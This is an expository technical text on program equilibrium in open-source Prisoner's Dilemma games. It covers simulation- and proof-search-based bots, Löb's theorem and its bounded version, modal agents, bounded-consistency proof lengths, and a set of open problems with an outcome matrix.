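Cooper and colleagues almost completely characterise the possible equilibria for TimeStepBot-style programs without shared random numbers. The main condition is that no player gains by deviating with some probability q if each of the others punishes independently with probability q. The necessary conditions they prove differ from the sufficient ones only by a small margin.

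Other simulation-based programs can do better in some games. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, player 1 ends up with $4 and player 2 with $2. Programs like TimeStepBot cannot sustain this outcome, because if player 2 keeps everything with a small probability q, it gains 4q on average and loses only about 2q from punishment.

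Player 1 can solve this by running player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sending the money only if both runs are fair. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair and simulates nobody, so running it twice starts no regress. If player 2 were greedy with probability q instead, player 2's expected payoff would be

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is less than 2 for every q above zero.

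Two ways to go beyond TimeStepBot are to take several samples and to give each player's time step a different distribution. Cooper and colleagues give an example of the second with a government and 99 citizens, in which the government should stay democratic and the citizens should pay their taxes. Citizens might evade taxes only at very late time steps, and to deter this, the government's program must be more likely than theirs to reach those steps. To deter the government from becoming a dictatorship, its program must not be too much more likely than theirs to reach earlier steps. TimeStepBot's rule cannot satisfy both requirements, whatever value of ε each player uses, but other distributions can.

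Satisfying these requirements does not prove that an equilibrium exists. Cooper and colleagues sketch programs that combine several samples with different time-step distributions, but only conjecture which payoffs these programs can reach. Nobody has determined exactly which equilibria simulation can support without shared randomness, even for two players.

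## Searching for a proof of what the opponent will do

Programs that run each other need a stopping rule, because each run can start another. A program can instead look for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do, without running it.

### How a proof can replace a run

Consider this opponent:

```
def RootSeeker(opponent):
    for x in 1, 2, ..., 10**30:
        for y in 1, 2, ..., 10**30:
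            if x*x == 2*y*y:
                return D
    return C
```

RootSeeker tries 10⁶⁰ pairs of numbers before it returns C, so in practice nobody could run it to the end, but a short proof shows what it returns. Suppose some pair satisfied x² = 2y², and take the pair with the smallest x. Then x is even, so we can write x = 2z, which gives y² = 2z². Then (y, z) is another such pair, and y is smaller than x, which contradicts the choice of x. The test therefore never succeeds, both loops end, and RootSeeker returns C.

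In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof. Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough for the proofs in this section. One can encode a program's text and the steps of its run as numbers, so "Program q outputs C on the text of p" becomes a statement of arithmetic. As Critch and colleagues point out, this works for any programming language, so the players can use different ones.

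Duclaux and colleagues observe that a completed run also counts as a proof, because one can write out its steps in the formal language. Proofs can therefore establish everything that finished runs can, sometimes in far less space.

A program can search for a proof by checking every text of at most k symbols. There are finitely many such texts and each check halts, so the search always halts, even if the opponent would run forever.

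### DupocBot(k)

Critch and colleagues use this search in a program whose name abbreviates "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
def DupocBot_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent outputs C on my_text"):
        return C
    return D
```

The limit k affects even the simplest matches. DupocBot(10) defects against CooperateBot because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits into ten symbols. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, more than enough for a proof about a program that always plays the same action.

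A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and this statement refers to DupocBot(k), whose text contains the number k. If k were written as a row of k strokes, no proof could fit within the limit. In binary, k takes only about log₂ k digits, so a large enough limit leaves room for the rest of the proof.

A proof system is sound if every statement it proves is true. DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the proof system is sound, that opponent does cooperate, so DupocBot(k) is unexploitable at every k. In particular, DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot at every k, because "DefectBot cooperates" is false and therefore has no proof of any length.

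The guarantee fails if the proof system is unsound. An inconsistent system, for example, proves every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", so a DupocBot that used one with a large enough k would cooperate with DefectBot and get −1.

If two DupocBots cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 2 against an unexploitable one. It is less obvious that they do cooperate.

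### Two copies of DupocBot

When DupocBot(k) plays its own copy, it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy cooperates only if it finds the same proof. In a series of talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome of this match or the equivalent one for CupodBot, the mirror-image program. Around 95% guessed that the search would fail.

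Both copies are deterministic and halt, so exactly one outcome occurs. They cooperate if a proof of at most k symbols exists, and defect if none does. This rules out the idea that the outcome is open because cooperation and defection are both consistent. The most common reasoning was that no finite proof could exist, because the first copy would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on.

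For large enough k, such a proof does exist. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof. Löb's theorem states that, for a system S that includes Peano Arithmetic,

if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

S can prove □φ → φ, or "if φ is provable, then φ is true", only when it can prove φ itself, even though we believe that provable statements are true. For example, if φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1", which is the claim that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Levine notes that this result is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction.

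For some statements, the condition is easy to prove because a proof of the statement would make it true. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. The statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy is of this kind.

The simplest case has no limit on proof length. Barasz and colleagues define a FairBot that cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so φ is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's definition. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves φ, and both copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

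The same reasoning does not show that the copies defect. A proof that FairBot defects would not cause FairBot to defect, because FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation.

### The bounded version

DupocBot(k) stops at k symbols, so the existence of some proof is not enough. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved a version that keeps track of length. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p[k] be a statement that mentions the number k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

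If S proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k above some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂.

Critch and colleagues list what the proof system must be able to do:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k with a number of symbols proportional to log k.
- It can introduce abbreviations for long expressions.
- If a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that this proof exists, using at most a fixed multiple of ℓ symbols.

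Let p[k] be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds for every k.

The proof of the theorem uses a second, much smaller limit g(k), which could be the square of log k. It goes as follows.

1. Let Ψ[k] be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]". A sentence can refer to itself in this way by the same kind of construction that lets a quine print its own text.
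2. Suppose Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then one can also prove p[k]. Write down the proof of Ψ[k], add a proof that this proof exists, and apply Ψ[k]. By the last assumption in the list, the total length is roughly proportional to g(k), which is below k when k is large.
3. So if Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. DupocBot(k) then finds that proof and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. We have now shown that a short proof of Ψ[k] would make p[k] true, and this is exactly what Ψ[k] asserts. The argument therefore proves Ψ[k].
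4. S can carry out this argument for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length. Applying it to one particular k only requires inserting the digits of k, which adds a number of symbols proportional to log k. For large k the result is shorter than g(k), so Ψ[k] has the short proof that step 2 supposed. Step 2 then gives a proof of p[k] within k symbols.

Both copies of DupocBot(k) find this proof and cooperate.

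Because Ψ[k] refers to itself, the argument needs only one proof about another proof, rather than an endless chain of them. The argument also doesn't need to follow the search step by step, because it relies only on the fact that DupocBot(k) finds a proof of at most k symbols whenever one exists, which is clear from its code. Two BudgetBots fail because each has to carry out all of the other's steps and then at least one more. DupocBot's search takes vastly more than k steps, but a proof about its result can still have fewer than k symbols.

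Critch and colleagues call Ψ abstract and hard to relate to the players. They ask whether a proof could instead refer to itself directly. Its first line would be "this proof is a proof of C". It would follow that C has a proof and so, by Löb's condition, that C is true. They conjecture that one can prove Löb's theorem this way.

### A machine-checked proof

The last assumption in the list is the most demanding because it requires the system to verify its own proofs in few symbols. Critch's general theorem allows longer verifications, within limits, but doesn't establish how long they are in any particular system. Duclaux and colleagues give an upper bound for one system, which consists of Peano Arithmetic, two symbols for the actions, and an axiom about those symbols. They prove that if a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove this fact in a number of symbols that grows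 no faster than a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ.

This is much weaker than the linear bound that Critch and colleagues assumed, but it is enough, because Step 2 verifies only a proof of length g(k), a fixed power of log k, which is less than k for large enough k. Cooperation between two copies of DupocBot(k) for large k is therefore a theorem about this system and needs no unproved assumption about proof lengths.

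Duclaux and colleagues formalized the result in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after checking every step. The bound on verification takes up 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but this does not weaken the result because Lean checks every proof the same way. A reader who trusts Lean and the library of mathematical logic behind the project must still check that the definitions describe the intended game. The preprint lists ten of these definitions.

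### Modal agents

Without limits on proof length, it becomes much easier to find the outcome of a match. Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, whose actions depend only on which statements about the opponent's actions are provable. The statements may concern what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot's rule, for example, is

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).

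CooperateBot, DefectBot and PrudentBot are also modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because its rule depends on the opponent's text.

When two modal agents meet, their rules form a pair of simultaneous equations. Van der Hoek and colleagues also obtained simultaneous equations, but theirs could have no solution, one or several. For modal agents, the conditions refer to what can be proved about the actions instead of to the actions themselves, and the equations always have exactly one solution.

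An algorithm can find the solution without searching for proofs. It evaluates the rules at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts □φ as true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ counts as true there. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values give the actual outcome.

Take two FairBots. The first cooperates exactly when □(the second cooperates) is true, and the second exactly when □(the first cooperates) is true. The table compares this match with one between FairBot and DefectBot:

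| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First FairBot, against the second** | C | C | C | C |
| **Second FairBot, against the first** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot, against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **DefectBot, against FairBot** | D | D | D | D |

At level 0, both FairBots cooperate because every provability statement counts as true. At level 1, each cooperates because the other did at level 0, and the same happens at every later level. DefectBot defects at level 0, so from level 1 on, □(DefectBot cooperates) is false and FairBot defects against it.

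The calculation always ends. As the level rises, a provability statement can switch from true to false but never back, because □φ is false at every level above one where φ is false. If no statement switches between two successive levels, none will switch later. The calculation therefore needs at most about as many levels as there are provability statements in the rules. Critch and colleagues say that a program two of them wrote to work out these matches is efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of agents.

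Barasz and colleagues also prove that modal agents treat two opponents alike whenever Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponents act alike against every agent. A program that always halts cannot treat all equivalent opponents alike unless it takes the same action against every opponent. This limit does not apply to FairBot, because a real program that followed FairBot's rule would not always halt. Against DefectBot, it would search forever for a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

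Results about modal agents can fail to hold for other programs. JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It is equivalent to FairBot, and no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that compares texts can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against every other program. JustBot cooperates with this program and gets −1.

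Barasz and colleagues state that, with suitable limits on proof length, all their theorems also hold for programs that halt. But Critch and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to establish bounded versions of all modal agents, particularly those whose cooperation depends on another program's search failing.

### Which cooperators the search recognises

DupocBot does not need its opponent to share its text. Take two versions of DupocBot(k) that differ by a renamed variable. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues use the following argument for two different FairBots:

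1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

When the searches are limited, each program needs a few extra lines of proof to derive the half it is looking for from "A and B". Applying the bounded theorem with a limit of k/2 instead of k leaves room for these lines. The two versions then cooperate for large k, unlike two CliqueBots that differ in this way.

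The preprint of Critch's article (Critch 2016) extends cooperation to a broad class of differently written programs called G-fair. Roughly, a G-fair program cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation is easy enough to verify.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that they do so if both systems can prove everything that some suitable common system proves. The two systems may even contradict each other. For example, one can be Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. A FairBot that uses this system still cooperates with an ordinary FairBot, but the other player could exploit it by submitting a program that looks for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic and cooperates only if it finds one. The false axiom implies that this program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates with it. The program actually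 searches forever, and under rules that count running forever as defection, FairBot's player gets −1.

A program can also search for a proof of a weaker statement. Critch and colleagues describe CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It is unexploitable, and for large k it cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot(k). Its rule resembles the more demanding wording of van der Hoek and colleagues, which had no coherent outcome against DefectBot, but CIMCIC(k) defects against DefectBot. The statement is then true because CIMCIC(k) does not cooperate. It has no proof within k symbols, though, because finding one would make CIMCIC(k) cooperate and the statement false.

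### Cooperators without a short proof

A successful search shows only that the opponent will cooperate in this match. If the search fails, it shows only that there is no proof of this with k symbols or fewer.

DupocBot(k)'s choice depends on what it can prove. It cooperates with RootSeeker at a moderate k because there is a short proof that the equation x² = 2y² has no solution. Suppose we replace the equation with another that also has no solution among the numbers tried, but with no short proof of this. The modified program still always cooperates, so it is still equivalent to CooperateBot, but the shortest proof that it cooperates may be little more than a record of 10⁶⁰ failed attempts. In that case, DupocBot(k) defects against it unless k is enormous.

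No choice of k avoids this. DupocBot(k) is unexploitable, so it defects against the OppositeBot that does the opposite of DupocBot(k), and that OppositeBot therefore cooperates with everybody. But no proof of k symbols or fewer shows that it cooperates with DupocBot(k). A DupocBot with a much larger limit could find a longer proof, such as a record of the whole failed search, but it would likewise fail to find a proof that its own OppositeBot cooperates with it.

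DupocBot therefore rewards only cooperation that it can verify. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives other players a reason to write clear programs. If an opponent is "spaghetti code" that the search cannot analyse, DupocBot defects against it even if it cooperates. A player who did not write their program, or cannot simplify it, cannot fix this by making the code clearer.

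### The cost of the search

The number of texts to check grows exponentially with k, and Oesterheld has suggested that this may prevent such programs from being used at all. Duclaux and colleagues also call the search impractical, and determine the outcome of each match by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them.

Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not affect its result. If both programs first try the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish the search in a fraction of a second. This works best when the players have agreed on the details of their programs, because a proof about one program's source code may not apply to another's. To cooperate with unfamiliar programs, DupocBot would need rules of thumb for finding proofs, like those in theorem-proving software. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such DupocBots could cooperate on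 an ordinary computer, and ask how much their source code could differ and still allow them to cooperate.

Checking candidate proofs in a better order does not shorten a failed search, because the program still has to reject every candidate. Against DefectBot, the program could also look for a proof that the opponent defects. If it finds one, it can stop, because a sound proof system cannot also prove that the opponent cooperates.

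Nobody has worked out how large k has to be for two copies to cooperate. The bounded theorem shows only that some threshold k₂ exists, and the degree-16 bound does not suggest a practical figure. Even if step 2 had to verify a proof of only log₂ k symbols and every constant were 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would stay below k only once k exceeded about 3.5 × 10³². The true threshold could be far lower, because the bound is only an upper limit on the length of verification.

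Levine lists finding the threshold as an open problem. Players could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to choose the limit. As a first step, he suggests tabulating the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate under a weak proof system.

### Programs that resist proof

These results concern short programs written for human readers. Duclaux and colleagues identify the difference between such programs and large neural networks as a main obstacle to applying the theory to AI systems. Levine notes that even the engineers who design current AI systems often cannot understand how the systems reason, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning.

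In principle, one can still prove what a deterministic network outputs on a given text by recording its calculations. For a network that uses 100 billion numerical weights, this record would have at least 100 billion steps. A much shorter proof would have to rely on some understanding of how the network reaches its decision. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on how networks work internally will identify features that other programs can reason about.

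Critch and colleagues also describe a version of DupocBot that relies on something weaker than a proof of a definite action. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q itself. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95. This version allows for opponents that randomise, but it still requires a proof about their code.

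Levine points to logical induction, a method that assigns something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A program could use it to estimate whether an opponent will cooperate before a proof is available. But a program that relies on an estimate can mistakenly cooperate with a defector, which DupocBot never does if its proof system is sound.

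## Proving that another program's search fails

DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although defecting would earn 3. PrudentBot gets the extra point by also checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot.

### PrudentBot's second check

Barasz and colleagues define PrudentBot, like their FairBot, without a limit on proof length:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent outputs C on my_text"
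       and PA+1 proves "opponent outputs D on text_of_DefectBot":
        return C
    return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, and PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with one extra axiom, which states that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is also unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues prove that some check of this kind is necessary, because a modal agent that considers only the current match can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

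The second check needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that DefectBot defects, but if it were inconsistent, it would also prove that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that FairBot's search fails therefore requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

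The method of levels for modal agents gives the same answer. Every provability statement counts as true at level 0, including "PA proves a contradiction", so "PA is consistent" is false there.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | All later levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot defects against DefectBot** | false | true | true |
| **PA proves that it does** | true | false | false |
| **If PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot** | true | true | true |
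| **PA proves this implication** | true | true | true |

Proving something in PA+1 amounts to proving in PA that it follows from PA's consistency, so FairBot passes the second check. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate, just as two FairBots do. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against a copy of itself.

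### A failure without a short proof

A program that always halts must limit its search, so the difficulty in proving that the search fails is the length of the proof. A successful search is easy to verify, because the proof it finds is sufficient evidence. If a search through all texts of at most k symbols fails, the obvious way to prove it is to list every text with the reason for rejecting it, and the length of that list is exponential in k. Sometimes a much shorter proof of failure exists, but not always.

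Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that it defects:

```
def AntiBot_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot_k outputs D on its own text"):
        return C
    return D
```

If the search succeeded, AntiBot(k) would output C on its own text, and the proof system would have proved a false statement. So if the system is sound, the search fails and AntiBot(k) defects. The statement "AntiBot(k) outputs D on its own text" is then true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

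When a k-symbol search fails, there is not always a proof of at most k symbols of what the searching program does as a result. AntiBot(k) is a counterexample. When its search fails, it outputs D. A proof of this with at most k symbols is what AntiBot(k) was searching for, so if one existed, the search would have succeeded.

AntiBot(k) is the bounded-proof counterpart of the sentence in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes the bounded version as a sentence asserting that it has no proof of length at most m.

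### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

AntiBot is an artificial opponent, but the same difficulty arises whenever a program cooperates because its search failed. One such program is CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues add a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot(k):

```
def CupodTrollBot_k(opponent):
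    if proof_search(k, "opponent is the text of CupodBot_k"):
        return D
    return C
```

When CupodTrollBot(k) plays DupocBot(k), it tries to prove a false statement, so its search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot(k) cooperates in return only if a proof of at most k symbols shows that CupodTrollBot(k) will cooperate, and hence that its k-symbol search will fail. If such a proof exists, both players get 2. Otherwise DupocBot's player gets 3 and CupodTrollBot's player gets −1.

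It is easy to prove that DupocBot's text differs from CupodBot's, but hard to show that the proof system, S, does not also have a short proof that the texts are the same. S could have such a proof only if it were inconsistent. Conversely, any statement can be proved from a contradiction in a few more lines, so a proof that the search fails also shows that S has no contradiction much shorter than k symbols.

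DupocBot's action therefore depends on a statement of bounded consistency. Con(n) is the statement that S cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if DupocBot(k) finds the proof it needs, then S can prove Con(n), for some n only slightly below k, in only slightly more than k symbols.

Replacing CupodTrollBot's search with the comparison `opponent == text_of_CupodBot_k` avoids the problem. For large k, the new version behaves exactly like the old one. DupocBot(k) can follow the comparison step by step, prove that the result is C, and cooperate. Whether DupocBot(k) also cooperates with the original version is an open question.

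### How long a proof of bounded consistency must be

For each n, S can prove Con(n) by checking finitely many texts, but the shortest proof needs at least about n^ε symbols, for some constant ε above zero. Duclaux and colleagues credit this lower bound to Friedman, who did not publish it, and to Pudlák in 1986.

The argument resembles the one about AntiBot. Let δ be the sentence "this sentence has no proof of at most m symbols", which is true. If δ had such a proof, S could verify it and combine the result with δ to get a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues' bound on the length of the verification, a polynomial of degree 16, would limit this contradiction to roughly m¹⁶ symbols. So Con(m¹⁶) implies δ, and S can prove this implication in few symbols. Since δ has no proof of m symbols or fewer, a proof of Con(m¹⁶) needs nearly m symbols. Setting n = m¹⁶ gives a lower bound of roughly n^(1/16)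 on the length of a proof of Con(n).

This bound is weak. For n = 10³², ignoring constants, it rules out only proofs of fewer than about 100 symbols. A more efficient way to verify proofs gives a stronger bound, and some proof systems allow one. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports a lower bound proportional to n/(log n)² for a system with a particular extra rule of inference. Urquhart's *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (2018) traces this bound to a 1987 paper by Pudlák.

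In the other direction, Pudlák proved that a polynomial number of symbols is enough, a result that *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) states for Peano Arithmetic. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) recounts that Pudlák and Friedman had earlier and independently conjectured the opposite, that a theory could not efficiently rule out short proofs of its own inconsistency.

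A polynomial bound on proof length is not enough for DupocBot(k), because its proof has to fit into k symbols when CupodTrollBot's search has the same limit. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols.

If Pudlák's upper bound carries over to S, which is Peano Arithmetic with a small addition, a DupocBot whose limit is a suitable power of k would cooperate with CupodTrollBot(k). The open question therefore matters most when the two programs have similar limits. A larger limit may not help if the opponent searches in a stronger system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T plus the axiom that T is consistent.

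Bounded consistency also has no counterpart to the single proof, covering all large k, that lets two DupocBots cooperate. If S could prove Con(n) for all n at once, inserting the digits of n would give a proof of about log n symbols, far below the lower bound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also rules out a single proof for all n, since it would establish that S is consistent.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

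CupodBot looks like the more generous of the two programs. It never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten symbols, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short.

Critch and colleagues show, however, that two CupodBots with the same large k defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations that cooperate only because they know little about each other could also end up defecting. If each would defect once it could predict the other's defection, letting them inspect each other's internal rules could end the cooperation.

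Critch and colleagues list the match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) as one of the ten open problems in their paper. They conjecture that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This would follow if the programs were exact mirror images, because they would then have to take opposite actions, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. But they argue that exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker represents C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a statement about D could need a longer proof than the corresponding statement about C.

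Duclaux and colleagues answer the objection by choosing a proof system, S, in which the exchange works. S has one symbol for each action and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof leaves the axioms of Peano Arithmetic unchanged, because they do not contain the symbols. It turns the action axiom into its mirror image, which is also an axiom of S. The result is a valid proof of the mirrored statement, with the same number of symbols as the original proof. The exchange also has to change the programs' names inside S correctly, so Duclaux and colleagues construct names for which it turns "DupocBot(k)" into "CupodBot(k)".

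The rest of the argument is short:

1. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it. CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that DupocBot(k) defects against it.
2. These statements are mirror images, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
3. If both did, DupocBot(k) would cooperate and CupodBot(k) would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot(k) is unexploitable.
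4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

DupocBot's player gets 3 and CupodBot's player gets −1 for any k. So two CupodBots with a large k are not in equilibrium, since either player could switch to DupocBot and get 3 instead of 0.

### The DIMCID example

Duclaux and colleagues also dispute Critch and colleagues' answer to an exercise marked "easy", which is that DIMCID(k) and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" that is at most k symbols long. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues' answer seems right because CooperateBot never defects.

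But if DIMCID defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true of every opponent, including CooperateBot, because "I cooperate" is false. A few more lines would therefore turn a proof that DIMCID defects into the proof that DIMCID searches for, and finding that proof would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough. DIMCID then defects against CooperateBot and earns 3, and the same argument shows that it defects against any other opponent.

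This argument does not use S's symmetry. Critch and colleagues also rely on the bounded theorem, and applying it with a limit of k/2 leaves room for the extra lines, so their published answer appears to be wrong for large k in their setting too.

### Open problems and the outcome matrix

Duclaux and colleagues report results on four of the ten open problems:

| Open problem | Result for the proof system S |
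|---|---|
| **3: DupocBot against CupodBot** | DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k |
| **5: CupodBot against CIMCIC** | Depends on unsolved questions about proof length |
| **6: DupocBot against DIMCID** | Both defect, for large k |
| **9: PrudentBot with limited searches** | Such a program exists, but its cooperation with its copy depends on proof length |

Problem 6 follows from the result about DIMCID, since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

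In problem 5, both programs cooperate if CIMCIC(k) finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If it doesn't, CupodBot may prove that CIMCIC defects, in which case both defect. If both searches fail, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues add that if either search succeeded, S would have a proof of bounded consistency of about the length that nobody knows to be possible.

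The answer to problem 9 is only partly satisfying. The bounded PrudentBot(k) makes both checks in S, with k symbols for each. To cooperate with DupocBot(k) or its own copy, it has to prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which again means proving that a k-symbol search fails. If no such proof fits into k symbols, it defects against both, losing the cooperation that makes the original PrudentBot attractive.

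A player could instead make the second check in S plus the axiom that S is consistent, as Barasz and colleagues do with PA+1. In that system, one short argument proves that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k. Duclaux and colleagues do not do this, because all their programs search in the same system.

The task in Problem 10 is to write a program for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The program should first search for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach only if both searches fail. Critch and colleagues see no obvious way to apply the bounded theorem here, because the second search matters only once the first has failed.

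Duclaux and colleagues also work out the matches among twelve programs, including each program against itself. They decide 69 of the 78 pairings and leave 9 conditional on facts about proof length. Six of the programs are enough to show the pattern. Each cell gives the row program's action first, for large k, and a question mark means that the outcome shown assumes the relevant proofs do not fit into k symbols:

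| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CupodTrollBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | D, C? | C, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | D, D | C, D? |
| **CupodTrollBot** | C, C | C, D | C, D? | D, D | C, C | C, D? |
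| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C? | D, C? | C, C |

All nine conditional pairings involve DupocBot or CIMCIC, the two programs that cooperate only after finding a proof. The opponent doesn't have to search for proofs. DBot, for instance, runs its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot(k) has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.

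These results come from a recent preprint, and some of them depend on the proof system it uses. The result for DupocBot against CupodBot requires that the two action symbols be interchangeable, so the conjecture of Critch and colleagues remains open for systems without this symmetry. The nine conditional outcomes depend on how S counts the symbols in a proof, so they could be different in another system. The argument about AntiBot requires only soundness, so it applies much more widely.

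### Equilibria that depend on proof length

When an outcome in the matrix is unknown, its payoffs are unknown too, which can leave a player's best response unknown. For example, the outcome of DupocBot(k) against CupodTrollBot(k) depends on whether the proof that DupocBot needs fits within its length limit. If it does not fit, DupocBot's player gets 3, the highest possible payoff, while CupodTrollBot's player gets −1 and would do better with DefectBot. If it does fit, both players get 2. CupodTrollBot's player cannot do better, because 2 is the most that anyone can earn against DupocBot, but DupocBot's player could get 3 by submitting DefectBot, with which CupodTrollBot also cooperates. The pair is not an equilibrium in either case, but which player gains by switching depends on the length of the proof.

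For two copies of the bounded PrudentBot(k), even the equilibrium itself is in doubt. If the proofs they need do not fit, both copies defect and earn 0. Either player could then switch to this program:

```
def PrudentPartner(opponent):
    if opponent == text_of_PrudentBot_k:
        return C
    return D
```

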